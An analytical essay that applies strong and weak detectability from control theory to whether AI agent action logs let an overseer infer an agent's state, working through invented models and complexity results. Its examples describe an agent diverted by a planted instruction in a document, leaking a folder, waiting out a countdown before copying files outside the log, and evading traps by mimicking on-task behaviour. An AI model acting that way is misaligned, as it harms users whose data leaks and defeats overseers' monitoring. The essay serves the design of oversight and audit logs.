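# Can an AI agent's state be inferred from its action log? Strong and weak detectability as a test of log sufficiency

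## The question, and the model of states and events behind it

Detectability is a property from control theory that applies to systems that jump between distinct states, such as a machine that is idle, then running, then broken. Such a system is detectable if an observer who sees only some of the jumps can still work out which state it is in. People who supervise AI agents often have little more than a record of the agent's actions. Detectability might therefore serve as a test of whether that record is enough to infer the agent's state.

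Suppose an office agent can read documents, edit drafts and send email. A user asks it to revise some contracts using the papers in one folder, and to email each finished draft to the firm's outside counsel. An overseer (the person or program that reads the log and tries to infer the agent's state) joins partway through and sees three new lines: the agent read a document, edited a draft, and sent an email. The overseer can't tell from these lines whether the agent is still doing the user's task. One of the documents may have contained a planted sentence telling any AI that reads it to forward the folder to a stranger, and an agent that obeyed could leave the same three lines.

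Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a similar case, invented for teaching. A firm says that a person approves every external email. On 6 March 2026, its document agent sends an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its own chat window. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a permission covering it. Every line of the agent's log may be accurate without establishing whether a person approved the email. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same point about tool histories in general, which may show that a message went out but not which user request authorized the recipient.

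### Agents, harnesses and log schemas

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, together with the software that runs it, called the harness. The harness calls the model, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, and returns the results. (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) instead uses "harness" for the infrastructure of a test, and "scaffold" for the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model.) The harness usually also writes the action log, which is the sequence of tool calls and other events. The log schema specifies which events go into the log and with which fields.

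Log schemas vary widely in how much they record. TRACE, the test set-up in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), records the system prompt, the full context before every model call, every tool definition and tool call, the history of each stored memory, and every change to a file in the workspace. Zhao points to a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, current in September 2026, that requires far less. Its seven minimum audit fields include the action that an agent requested, but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. An overseer whose log met only that minimum would learn that the office agent sent something, but not to whom.

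An agent's own record may omit some events. According to *AgentSpy* (2026), an agent's trajectory, its step-by-step record, contains only what the agent reports about itself. The AgentSpy tool instead records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. Among runs that passed all their tests, it detected reads of the grading files in 7% and unrelated activity in 18%.

### States, events and the projection

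A discrete event system is a model with separate states that changes state only when an event occurs. Yin (2019), in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, writes it as

G = (X, Σ, δ, X₀)

where X is a finite set of states, Σ a finite set of events, and X₀ the set of states in which the system may start. The transition function δ gives, for a state and an event, the states that can follow. There may be several. The model does not have to predict what the agent will do, only to list what it could do.

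The events fall into two groups: observable events, Σₒ, and unobservable events, Σᵤₒ. For an agent's log it is the schema that draws the line. An event with an entry is observable, and an event that changes the state but leaves no entry is unobservable. The projection P turns a full run into its log by erasing the unobservable events. Formally, P(ε) = ε for the empty run ε, and for a run s followed by one more event σ,

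P(sσ) = P(s)σ if σ is observable, and P(sσ) = P(s) if it is not.

If the schema covers only tool calls, an agent that reads a document, adopts a planted instruction and sends an email produces the log "read, send". Many different runs can project to the same log, so the log may not be enough to infer the agent's state.

A schema can also record an event but omit details that distinguish it from other events. If it omits recipients, an email to counsel and an email to a stranger produce the same entry. In the model, both emails share one event name, and that name can lead to more than one state.

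Yin makes the standard assumptions that some event is possible in every state and that no cycle consists only of unobservable events. Without the second assumption, an agent could keep changing state forever while adding nothing to the log.

### Updating a state estimate by hand

The state estimate is the set of all states the system could be in, given the log so far. A state x belongs to the estimate for a log α if some run s from a state in X₀ can end in x and has P(s) = α.

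For example, a small invented model of the office agent has three states. In Gathering, the agent reads the folder for the user. In Drafting, it revises a contract for the user. In Diverted, it follows the planted instruction to collect files and send them to a stranger. The schema records only the tool names "read", "edit" and "send". The one unobservable event, "divert", happens when the agent starts following an instruction from something it has read.

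| State | read | edit | send | divert (no entry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | stays in Gathering | goes to Drafting | cannot happen | goes to Diverted |
| Drafting | goes to Gathering | stays in Drafting | goes to Gathering | cannot happen |
| Diverted | stays in Diverted | cannot happen | stays in Diverted | cannot happen |

The overseer joined mid-run and doesn't yet know which state the agent is in, so the estimate starts as {Gathering, Drafting, Diverted}. After each new log entry, the overseer replaces every state in the estimate with the state or states that the entry leads to from there, dropping any state in which the entry could not have happened. The overseer then adds every state the agent could have reached since by unobservable events.

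The log from the opening example has three entries:

1. "read". An agent that was gathering or drafting is now gathering, and a diverted agent is still diverted. A gathering agent may also have been diverted since, but Diverted is already in the set. The estimate is {Gathering, Diverted}.
2. "edit". A diverted agent in this model never edits, so Diverted drops out. A gathering agent that edits is now drafting. The estimate is {Drafting}, and the overseer knows the state exactly.
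3. "send". A drafting agent goes back to Gathering once it has sent the draft, and from there it can be diverted without an entry. The estimate is {Gathering, Diverted} again.

The overseer was certain of the agent's state for only one entry. If the log had been "read, send", the only possible state would be Diverted, because an agent on the user's task always edits before it sends. The overseer would then stay certain, because the table has no transitions out of Diverted.

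These estimates depend on the table. Suppose a diverted agent can go on editing, as it would have to in the opening example. Then the three estimates are {Gathering, Diverted}, {Drafting, Diverted} and {Gathering, Diverted}, and no log of any length lets this overseer rule out diversion. Now suppose the agent's behavior is the same but the schema also includes the recipient, and that the agent emails only counsel when it is on task and only strangers when it is diverted. If the third entry has a stranger's address, the estimate becomes {Diverted}. If it has counsel's address, the overseer knows that the agent was on task when it sent the email, but not whether it still is.

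Updating the state estimate from a live log takes little computation. Yin notes that each update takes only polynomial time, although computing every possible estimate in advance can take exponential time. Choosing the states is harder, and people disagree about what an agent's state is.

### What happened, what state, and what next

An overseer can put three different questions to a log.

A reader of an agent's action log can ask what happened, what state the agent is in now, and what it will do next. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats the question of what happened as one of action recoverability, the first of its five conditions for a defensible audit verdict. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) addresses what the agent will do next. It extracts small finite-state machines from the traces of language-model agents and uses them to predict the next step, predict failures and stop runs early.

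Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. At the end of the three-entry log above, the overseer knows which tools the agent called and in what order, but cannot tell whether the agent is gathering or diverted. Even if the overseer knew that the agent was gathering, that would not settle whether it will read or edit next. Detectability is about the agent's present state.

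Later entries also improve knowledge of earlier moments. Yin calls the result a delayed state estimate. In the first version of the office model, "read" leaves {Gathering, Diverted} as the possible states. Once "edit" arrives, the overseer can conclude that the agent was in Gathering just after the read, since a diverted agent could not have made the edit. A delayed estimate may be all an investigator needs after the fact, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to stop an agent before its next email.

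### Why the question matters now

Part of the reason is legal. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires every high-risk AI system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. The Article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for certain biometric systems. For other systems, it does not specify what the logs must contain beyond these purposes. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the duty from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

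So a provider has to keep logs, but Zhao observes that Article 12 does not say which records are enough to settle a given claim about a system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI systems, because many serious failures occur in delegation and oversight rather than in any single output.

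Researchers and officials have also asked for something similar outside legislation. An international exchange on AI safety, held in Singapore in May 2026, produced ten principles for managing agents. One of them, auditability, requires that authorized parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Decisions are harder to reconstruct and verify because a tool-call log contains only actions. The principle doesn't include a test for whether a particular schema meets this requirement.

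### Where detectability comes from

Shu, Lin and Ying (2007) introduced detectability in *Detectability of Discrete Event Systems*. They assumed that the system's initial state is unknown, and asked when a sequence of observations is enough to determine the current state and the states after it. Their main distinction is between strong detectability, where the estimate shrinks to a single state after a bounded number of observations on every run, and weak detectability, where this happens on at least one run. They also defined periodic versions of both, and intended the work for feedback control and fault diagnosis. In *On Verification of D-Detectability for Discrete Event Systems*, Balun and Masopust describe the 2007 definition as a generalization of notions of stability and observability from the 1980s and 1990.

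No published work appears to have applied detectability, by name, to the logs of AI agents. Applying it to them is therefore an inference from the theory. The office model above illustrates that inference and is not a finding about any real agent. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts techniques into anomaly detection, failure diagnosis, execution assessment and trustworthiness assessment, with no category for state estimation. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2026), a control-theory paper, suggests privacy in language models as a future application of opacity, the property that an observer can never be sure the system is in a secret state.

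Two papers on agents address similar problems without using detectability theory. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) considers two histories that differ in the outside world but look identical through a tool's interface. If no next action is safe after both, then no policy that sees only the interface can guarantee a safe action, however strong the model behind it. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves a related result for monitors. If two cases give the same observation but a property holds in only one of them, a monitor that relies on that observation must either raise a false alarm or miss a case. Both results concern cases that look alike at one moment, whereas detectability also concerns whether the ambiguity must eventually resolve as more log entries arrive.

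## What strong and weak detectability require

A log entry that leaves two states possible is a small problem if later entries always rule one of them out. The definitions of detectability specify which runs this must happen on and whether the overseer must stay certain afterwards.

### The four definitions

Shu and colleagues defined four kinds of detectability, which Masopust (2017) restates compactly in *Complexity of Deciding Detectability in Discrete Event Systems*. Let s be an infinite run of the system, and t any finite beginning of s. As before, P(t) is the log that t leaves. The log has |P(t)| entries, and R(P(t)) is the state estimate after it. When |R(P(t))| = 1, only one state is possible, so the overseer knows it.

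A system is strongly detectable if

∃n ∀s ∀t: if |P(t)| > n, then |R(P(t))| = 1.

Strong detectability requires some number n, the same for every run, such that the overseer always knows the current state once the log has more than n entries.

A system is weakly detectable if

∃n ∃s ∀t: if |P(t)| > n, then |R(P(t))| = 1.

Strong detectability requires that the overseer can determine the state from some point onward on every run. Weak detectability requires this on at least one run, even if that is one run out of millions.

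The periodic versions let the overseer lose track, as long as certainty keeps coming back. A system is strongly periodically detectable if

∃n ∀s ∀t ∃t′: tt′ is a beginning of s, |P(t′)| < n, and |R(P(tt′))| = 1.

Here t′ is a further stretch of the same run. At any point on any run, the overseer waits for fewer than n new entries before the estimate is a single state. Weak periodic detectability again replaces ∀s with ∃s, so the condition only has to hold on one run.

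A strongly detectable system has the other three properties, and weak periodic detectability is the easiest of the four to satisfy. Neither strong periodic detectability nor weak detectability implies the other.

None of these definitions limits the size of n. An agent whose state becomes clear only after ten thousand entries counts as strongly detectable, even if it sent a damaging email at entry twelve. Zhang and Giua note in *Instant detectability of discrete-event systems* that safety-critical uses may require knowing the state at all times, which neither strong nor weak detectability provides. Their instant strong detectability removes the waiting period by requiring that the overseer know the state from the start and after every entry.

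*On detectability of labeled Petri nets and finite automata* (Zhang and Giua, 2018) relaxes the requirement that a single n cover all runs. The resulting property, called eventual strong detectability, lies strictly between the strong and weak versions. For example, suppose an agent can open at most one web page during a run, and the next log entry shows whether the page diverted it. Each run has at most one uncertain moment, but that moment can come arbitrarily late, so no single n works for every run.

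### Runs that end and logs that go quiet

The definitions cover only infinite runs. Masopust therefore keeps the two standard assumptions introduced earlier, that the system never halts and that it has no unobservable loop. Together they guarantee that every finite log can be extended to an infinite one, so Yin can define strong detectability over finite logs and get the same property.

Most agents break the assumption that the system never halts. They finish the task, run out of budget, or stop when the user closes the session. Read literally, the definition of strong detectability applies only to infinite runs, so an agent whose runs all end is strongly detectable no matter what its log contains.

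*A unified concurrent-composition method* (Zhang, 2021) gives versions of strong and weak detectability for finite runs. The strong version requires a number k such that, on every finite run, the estimate is a single state after each entry past the kth. This version can fail even when the infinite version holds. Suppose an agent's state is always clear while it works, but its last entry, "finished", could mean that it deleted either its own temporary files or the user's. The infinite version holds because it covers only infinite runs, in which the agent never finishes and its state is always clear. The finite version fails because the overseer can't tell which files a completed job deleted, however long the job was.

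But the finite versions also have a gap. If the harness stops every run after 200 entries, then k = 200 satisfies the strong version for any log, since there is no 201st entry to check. Every system satisfies the weak version, with or without such a limit, because one can pick any finite run and choose a k larger than its length. For short runs, the overseer therefore has to fix k in advance, for instance at five entries. Zhang and Giua also describe finite-run forms of instant detectability, which avoid the problem because they allow no waiting period.

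The modeler can also handle runs that end by adding a final state in which the log repeats an "ended" entry forever. The result then depends on how many final states the modeler adds. If on-task and diverted runs lead to a single state called Ended, the estimate shrinks to {Ended} and the run counts as resolved, even if the overseer never found out whether the agent was diverted. Separate final states for the two outcomes avoid this. Alternatively, the modeler can treat a series of sessions as one long run, in which starting a new session is another event.

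An agent breaks the assumption about unobservable loops if it can keep changing state in ways the schema doesn't cover, for example by rewriting an unlogged memory file. Waiting for the user to reply doesn't break it, because no event occurs. Endless unlogged activity is a problem for the strong definition. If an agent makes three log entries and then works unlogged forever, its run satisfies the condition with n = 3, because the log never reaches a fourth entry.

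Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the verification of detectability for timed discrete event systems*, measure the delay in elapsed time instead of observed events, so a long silence counts toward the allowed delay. They also point out that a clock gives the observer extra information about the state. An agent log with reliable timestamps could support this version of detectability if someone had a model of how long the agent spends in each state.

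### A two-state agent

A very small invented model is enough to show that the four properties differ. The agent is on task in state 0 and following a planted instruction in state 1. It starts in state 0, and every event leaves an entry in the log.

| State | read | edit | send outside | restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (on task) | stays in 0 or goes to 1 | stays in 0 | cannot happen | stays in 0 |
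| 1 (diverted) | stays in 1 | stays in 1 | stays in 1 | goes to 0 |

"Send outside" is an email to a stranger. "Restart" means the harness starts the agent again with an empty context, which removes the planted text from the model's input.

Every event here is observable. The overseer is uncertain only because the log records the same "read" entry whether or not the document diverted the agent.

The observer is a second automaton that shows every state estimate that can arise. Its states are the estimates, and its transitions are labeled with log entries. The construction starts from the initial estimate, here {0}, and applies the update from the previous section for each possible entry. It repeats this for each new estimate until no new ones appear. For the two-state agent, this gives three estimates in total.

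| Estimate | after read | after edit | after send outside | after restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | {0,1} | {0} | cannot happen | {0} |
| {0,1} | {0,1} | {0,1} | {1} | {0} |
| {1} | {1} | {1} | {1} | {0} |

Either of two runs shows that the agent is weakly detectable. If it edits forever without reading anything, the estimate stays {0}. If its log starts with "read, send outside" and then records only edits, the estimate is {1} from the second entry onward.

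The agent is not strongly detectable. After a "read", the estimate stays at {0,1} however much the agent edits or reads. For any n, the agent can read once and then edit n more times, and the overseer still won't know its state. This also rules out strong periodic detectability, since the overseer never regains certainty if the agent only keeps reading and editing. An agent doing ordinary office work could read and edit like this all day.

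The three-state office model from the previous section gives the same results. If the agent keeps editing forever, the state estimate stays at {Drafting}, but if it keeps reading forever, the estimate stays at {Gathering, Diverted}. Zhang and Giua illustrate the distinction with a small automaton that can emit either a's forever or b's forever. After any number of a's it can be in only one state, but after any number of b's it could be in either of two.

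### Forced restarts and more informative entries

The two-state table allows a restart at any time but never requires one. Suppose the harness restarts the agent at least once in every fifty entries. Each state in the model then also needs a count of the entries since the last restart, which the overseer can get from the log. Every restart brings the estimate back to {0}. From any point on any run, the next restart is at most fifty entries away, so the agent is strongly periodically detectable with n = 51.

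Control theorists had a similar idea well before Shu and colleagues defined detectability for discrete event systems. In *Output Stabilizability of Discrete Event Dynamic Systems*, Ozveren and Willsky (1989) studied controllers that make a system pass through a chosen set of states infinitely often. In the stronger version of their property, the controller can also determine which of those states the system is passing through.

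For an overseer, though, this is a modest gain. If the agent reads straight after each restart and then edits until the next one, the overseer knows its state after only one entry in every fifty, and only because the harness has just reset it. The restart doesn't show which state the agent was in before, because both states lead to 0.

Yin defines a separate property, delayed detectability, for knowledge in hindsight. It requires that, after an initial period, the overseer can determine the state at any moment once a fixed number of later entries are available. The two-state agent fails this even with forced restarts. If the log is "read, edit, restart", the overseer can never tell from it whether the agent was diverted when it made the edit.

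Restarts also have to work as the table assumes. If a diverted agent can save the planted instruction in a file that it reloads after restarting, a restart from state 1 may lead back to state 1. The estimate then stays at {0,1}, and the agent is no longer strongly periodically detectable.

Weak detectability can fail even when restarts are forced. If the agent always begins a new session by reading its task file, and that file could contain a planted instruction, then every restart is followed by a read that takes the estimate from {0} to {0,1}. On every run, each restart makes the state certain again, but the read that follows makes it uncertain.

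Changing the log entries can help much more. Suppose the log distinguished reads that changed the agent's aim from reads that didn't. Every entry would then lead from a known state to exactly one next state. Starting from {0}, the overseer would always know the state, so the agent would be strongly detectable with no delay. Masopust notes that the state is always known in any system with one initial state and only observable events, each with a single outcome.

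Those entries are hard to produce. A harness can record which document the agent opened, but not whether the document changed the agent's aim, which is what the overseer is trying to infer. A program that scans documents for planted instructions could supply a guess, but each document it wrongly passed as clean would produce a false entry and make the overseer confident in a wrong conclusion.

The result also depends on knowing the agent's initial state. An overseer who joins midway starts with {0,1} as the possible states. If the agent only edits from then on, the overseer can never tell the two states apart, even with the improved log, so strong detectability fails again. Reading the log from the beginning or forcing a restart fixes this.

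### Who chooses the run

Weak detectability requires only that a revealing run exists, regardless of who brings it about or how likely it is. This is natural in the theory's original setting, where, as Zhang describes it, events occur spontaneously and no outside factor drives the system. With an AI agent, the model writes the tool calls, so the agent largely chooses the run. Anyone who planted an instruction in its documents also has some influence over the run, while an overseer who only reads the log has none.

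The two-state agent has two kinds of revealing run. In one, it edits forever without reading, so it isn't doing its job, which is to revise contracts using the papers in a folder. In the other, it sends something outside, but the action that reveals the diversion is also the leak. If a diverted agent keeps reading and editing, the set of possible states stays {0,1} for as long as it does so. This can happen without any intent to hide, since the agent may still be collecting files.

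Weak detectability can also hold for a log that can never reveal that an agent is diverted. Suppose on-task agents also send emails and the schema leaves out the recipient. "Send" is then possible in both states, so {1} disappears from the observer. The overseer cannot be sure on any run that the agent is diverted, which makes the diverted state opaque in the sense introduced earlier. The agent is still weakly detectable, because endless editing without reading keeps the estimate at {0}. Weak detectability is therefore of little use for choosing between this log and the earlier one, since both satisfy it.

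In control theory, *Resolution of initial-state in security applications of des* (2012) considers a user who wants to hide that a system started in one of a set of secret states. The user dictates what the system does, and so indirectly what an outside observer sees. If no user can hide the secret indefinitely, the system has a property called resolution of initial state. For agents, the corresponding question is whether a diverted agent can continue forever without revealing that it has been diverted. The two-state agent can do this by reading and editing. For an overseer, knowing whether an agent can do this is much more useful than knowing whether some revealing run exists.

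The overseer is better off if chance picks the run. *Detectability in stochastic discrete event systems* (2015) defines a form of detectability for systems whose events have probabilities, in which the observer estimates the current state with increasing certainty. Suppose a diverted agent had a 10% chance of sending something outside at each entry. The chance of it sending nothing outside in twenty entries would be only about 12%, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Twenty entries with nothing sent outside after the last read would then be fair evidence that the agent was on task, even though the estimate would formally remain {0,1}. But this calculation needs a stable rate, which an agent doesn't have if it chooses when to send or follows an instruction to wait until Friday.

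The weak properties are more informative when a system fails them. If a finite system isn't weakly periodically detectable, each state can be the only one in the estimate at most once in any run. If the same single-state estimate occurred twice, the system could repeat the steps in between forever, which would make it weakly periodically detectable. In a model with ten states, the estimate would therefore shrink to a single state at most ten times, however long the log grew. A schema with this problem needs changing, but passing the weak test is almost no reason to trust a schema.

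### Can tests steer the agent to a revealing run?

One could reply that overseers can set the agent tasks that steer it towards a run that reveals its state. Weak detectability would then be useful, because it would establish that such a run exists.

In the theory of testing finite-state machines, this kind of steering is called a homing experiment. A tester who doesn't know a machine's state gives it inputs and watches its outputs until only one current state is possible. *Adaptive Homing is in P* (Kushik and Yevtushenko, 2015) notes that a deterministic machine with n states, no two of which behave alike, always has a homing sequence of at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs. For ten states, the maximum is 45 inputs.

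Agents are rarely that predictable, because the same request can lead to different tool calls. Kushik and Yevtushenko explain that a homing experiment may not exist for a nondeterministic machine. The tester chooses the inputs, but the machine may respond in more than one way, and the test must end in a single known state whatever the responses are. A homing experiment does exist for their three-state example. The first input leaves two possible states, which depend on the machine's response, and a second input chosen to suit that response leaves only one.

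So a test has to succeed against every response, while weak detectability requires only one favorable run. Suppose the overseer of the two-state agent sets a trap by assigning an editing task with a stranger's address within easy reach. An on-task agent edits. A diverted agent might send the folder to the stranger, but the table also allows it to edit. If it edits, the estimate is still {0,1}, and the same can happen at every later trap. The test is guaranteed to work only if a diverted agent has to respond differently from an on-task one, and weak detectability does not establish that.

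A restart is the one input that always homes this agent, putting it in state 0 in a single step. But it destroys the evidence of the agent's state before the test, and that state is usually what an investigator wants to know. Testers use distinguishing sequences to find it, but according to *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019), some machines have none, even when the tester can adapt each input to the previous output. The two-state agent has none either, because a diverted agent can always respond to a task as an on-task agent would.

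Tests also have practical limits. They can't help someone who receives last month's log, because that run is already over. Testing a fresh copy of the agent reveals only the state of the copy, which never read the suspicious document. If the agent behaves differently when it thinks a task is a test, the model has to include that behavior, which gives a diverted agent another way to respond as an on-task agent would.

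I think the reply therefore succeeds only in part.

An overseer with enough control over the agent can prevent the runs that don't reveal its state, which is better than searching for one run that does. Shu and Lin (2013), in *Enforcing Detectability in Controlled Discrete Event Systems*, study this kind of control. They aim for certainty about the state, either permanently or periodically, on all the runs that remain. Banning the two-state agent from reading would achieve strong detectability, but the agent could then no longer use the papers in the folder.

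## How each property is checked, and at what cost

An agent can produce infinitely many different logs, so nobody can establish strong detectability by checking them one at a time. The problem is manageable for a finite model because it has only finitely many possible state estimates. When the model is a single finite automaton, checking strong detectability takes little computation, but checking weak detectability takes a lot, even though it is the less demanding property.

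### Conditions on the observer

Each of the four definitions corresponds to a condition on the observer, the automaton whose states are the possible estimates. The conditions concern cycles because an endless log follows an endless path through the observer, and with finitely many estimates, that path must keep returning to some of them. Masopust restates the conditions from Shu and Lin, who relied on the two standard assumptions about halting and unobservable loops.

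| Property | Condition on the cycles that the observer can reach |
|---|---|
| Strong | Every estimate on a cycle, or reachable from one, is a single state |
| Strong periodic | Every cycle contains at least one single-state estimate |
| Weak | Some cycle contains only single-state estimates |
| Weak periodic | Some cycle contains at least one single-state estimate |

In the observer of the two-state agent, "edit" leads from {0} back to {0}, a cycle that satisfies the weak condition. It also leads from {0,1} back to {0,1}, a cycle that violates both strong conditions.

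Strong detectability requires that no uncertain estimate lie on a cycle or be reachable from one. The reachability requirement matters for the earlier agent that can open at most one web page per run. Its one uncertain estimate is not on a cycle, but the agent can reach it from a cycle of edits, so the agent is not strongly detectable. The algorithm in Yin's tutorial checks only for uncertain estimates on cycles, so it would wrongly classify this agent as strongly detectable.

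The observer's drawback is that it can be very large. Any nonempty set of states could be an estimate, so an automaton with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 estimates. Many models have far fewer, and the three-state office model has only four of its seven possible estimates.

Other models come close to the limit. Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to behave normally until 29 more log entries have appeared, then copy the folder somewhere the log doesn't cover and go back to work. The model has one on-task state and 29 waiting states, one for each stage of the countdown. Any read could have started a countdown, so each combination of reads and edits in the last 29 entries gives a different estimate, or set of possible states. This 30-state model therefore has 2²⁹ estimates, or about 537 million.

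### Running two copies on the same log

Checking strong detectability doesn't require the observer. The alternative is to imagine two copies of the agent that produce the same log, and to work out whether they can still be in different states arbitrarily late. I'll call this the pair test. It has three steps:

1. List every pair of states in which the two copies could start.
2. From each pair, add the pairs that could come next. A log entry moves both copies, each by some event that leaves that entry. An unobservable event moves only one copy.
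3. Look for a cycle that includes at least one log entry and from which the copies can reach two different states.

If there is such a cycle, the system isn't strongly detectable. The copies can go around the cycle as often as they like before they separate, so the overseer can become uncertain after any number of entries. (The system must also be able to keep running after the copies separate, which the standard assumptions guarantee.)

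Zhang's proof that the test is exact establishes the converse by counting pairs of states. With n states there are n² pairs, so two runs that have the same log but are in different states after more than n² entries must have passed through some pair twice. The stretch between those two visits is a cycle.

This argument also limits how long the overseer of a strongly detectable system may have to wait to know its state. If such a system's model has 30 states, the overseer always knows the state once the log has more than 900 entries. If an agent's state is still unclear after 10,000 entries, the agent can be strongly detectable only if its model has at least 100 states.

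Both copies of the two-state agent start in state 0. The table shows which pairs of states can follow each pair. It leaves out (1,0), which mirrors (0,1).

| Pair | read | edit | send outside | restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | any of the four pairs | (0,0) | cannot happen | (0,0) |
| (0,1) | (0,1) or (1,1) | (0,1) | cannot happen | (0,0) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) |

From (0,0), "edit" leads back to (0,0), forming a cycle, and "read" can lead to (0,1), so the agent fails the test. For example, two copies of the agent edit drafts for any length of time and then open the same document, which diverts only one of them. The designer can also use the result to find what to fix, because it identifies the entry at which the two copies separate without any difference in their logs.

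The countdown agent fails in the same way. Its graph has at most 900 pairs, while its observer has 537 million estimates. The designer can stop the check at the first read that starts a countdown in only one copy.

Yin calls the graph of pairs a twin plant, and Zhang calls it a concurrent composition. Shu and Lin introduced a similar construction, the detector, in 2011. *New methods for verifying strong periodic detectability and strong periodic D-detectability* (Zhang, 2021) describes the detector as splitting each uncertain estimate into sets of two states. The detector can also be used to check strong periodic detectability, by applying the condition from the first table to its cycles.

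Strong periodic detectability can't be checked just by following two fixed runs. Suppose a diverted agent never reads again, and instead sends something outside at its next entry. If the agent reads forever, each new read shows that the previous one didn't divert it, but the new read might have. The estimate is {0,1} after every entry, although no two runs with this log stay in different states for more than one entry. The detector still has a cycle from {0,1} to itself, because its transitions cover everything that could follow from either state, so the agent correctly fails the test.

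In *Observability of Discrete Event Dynamic Systems* (1990), Ozveren and Willsky had already given a polynomial-time test for a similar periodic property, which requires the current state to be known exactly at moments separated by bounded numbers of transitions. Shu, Lin and Ying still used the exponential observer to check all four properties in 2007. Four years later, the detector made it possible to check the strong ones in polynomial time.

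### Why the weaker property is harder to check

Strong detectability fails if two runs have the same log but end in different states, and a loop lets this happen as late as one likes. A designer can show the failure by producing two such runs, without checking the agent's other runs.

Weak detectability needs a different check. The designer has to find one log for which every run that could have produced it ends in the same state. If there are ten possible states, that single log has to rule out nine of them. Finding one log that distinguishes the first state from the second, and another that distinguishes the first from the third, isn't enough. Because an entry that rules out one state may make another possible again, the designer generally has to track the full set of states the agent could be in.

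*A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhao, Yin and Li, 2022) explains why weak detectability is harder to check than strong detectability by writing both in HyperLTL, a language for statements that compare several runs of a system. Strong detectability means that for all runs, and for all other runs with the same log, the states come to agree. Weak detectability means that there is a run such that, for all other runs with the same log, the states come to agree. Each switch between "there is" and "for all" can make a HyperLTL formula exponentially harder to check. The formula for weak detectability has one switch, and the formula for strong detectability has none.

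The hardest part is finding a log that narrows the estimate to a single state, because the log may pass through an enormous number of larger estimates first. Checking whether the estimate can then remain a single state is easy, because there are only n single-state estimates and the designer can work out directly which of them lead to each other.

### What the complexity results say

Masopust proved that checking strong detectability, or its periodic version, is NL-complete. NL is a class of problems that need very little memory relative to the size of the input, and Masopust notes that parallel computers can solve them efficiently. The pair test needs so little memory because a search for a failure only has to store a few pairs at a time, such as the current pair and the one it must return to.

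Checking weak detectability or weak periodic detectability is PSPACE-complete, a result that Masopust credits to Zhang's 2017 work. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size and no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a polynomial-time algorithm for weak detectability would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. Almost no one expects such an algorithm to exist, though nobody has proved it impossible.

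The upper limit on memory comes from a search that stores the current estimate rather than the whole observer. *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017) describes such a search for systems with several components, and it also works for one. The search guesses the next log entry and replaces the estimate with the one that follows. When it reaches a single-state estimate, it can store that estimate and try to return to it through other single-state estimates. For a 30-state model, each estimate is a list of 30 yes-or-no values, but the search may still have to go through a huge number of estimates.

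With 30 states, there are 900 pairs and up to about 1.07 billion estimates, which an ordinary computer can go through. Doubling the number of states to 60 raises the number of pairs to 3,600, but the number of estimates can reach about 10¹⁸, far too many to list.

PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, but checking realistic agents may be hard even if they have simpler models. Masopust showed that weak detectability remains PSPACE-complete for almost the simplest automata that can run forever, with only three observable and two unobservable events. These automata are deterministic, and their only cycles are self-loops, in which an event leaves the system in the same state. An agent that moves through a fixed series of stages, and may stay at any stage for a while but never goes back, has this structure.

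A designer can check weak detectability in polynomial time if the log has only one kind of entry, which records that something happened but not what. Such a log would be of little use to an overseer, so I don't think this exception helps much. Despite the hardness results, a designer who builds a large model's observer one estimate at a time may find a suitable cycle after a few steps. For the two-state agent, the first "edit" is enough.

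### The reduction from automata intersection

The hardness proof shows how a question about logs can contain a much more general search problem, called automata intersection. Given a collection of deterministic automata that accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s, the task is to decide whether there is a string that all of them accept. This problem is known to be PSPACE-complete.

Zhang converts such a collection into one system whose weak detectability answers the question. In Masopust's version, the construction goes roughly as follows:

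1. Place all the automata side by side in one system. The observer doesn't know which one is running, so every automaton's starting state is a possible initial state.
2. Add two states, Pass and Fail, that the system can never leave. Pass is also a possible initial state.
3. Add a "check" event. It leads to Pass from every accepting state and to Fail from every other state of the automata.

Before the check, the estimate contains Pass and one state from each automaton, so the current state is never certain. After the check, the estimate is {Pass} if all the automata accepted the string, and {Pass, Fail} if at least one rejected it. The system is therefore weakly detectable exactly when some string is accepted by every automaton. Masopust also shows how to encode the check using only 0s and 1s, so the problem is hard even with only two kinds of log entry.

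Masopust found and corrected a small error in Zhang's proof. Zhang hadn't required the automata to be total, meaning that each has a move for every symbol in every state. An automaton with no move for the next symbol should count as rejecting the string, but in the combined system it drops out of the estimate, just as a diverted agent drops out of the office model's estimate on "edit". The estimate could then become {Pass} even though one automaton never accepted the string. Requiring total automata fixes this, because any missing move can be replaced by a move to an added state that rejects everything.

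The same construction can describe agents. Suppose an overseer knows that an agent is following one of ten workflows, but not which one. Checking whether any log would ever reveal the agent's state can amount to checking whether some sequence of steps completes all ten workflows. To check strong detectability, the designer only needs to look for two workflows that can't be told apart from the log.

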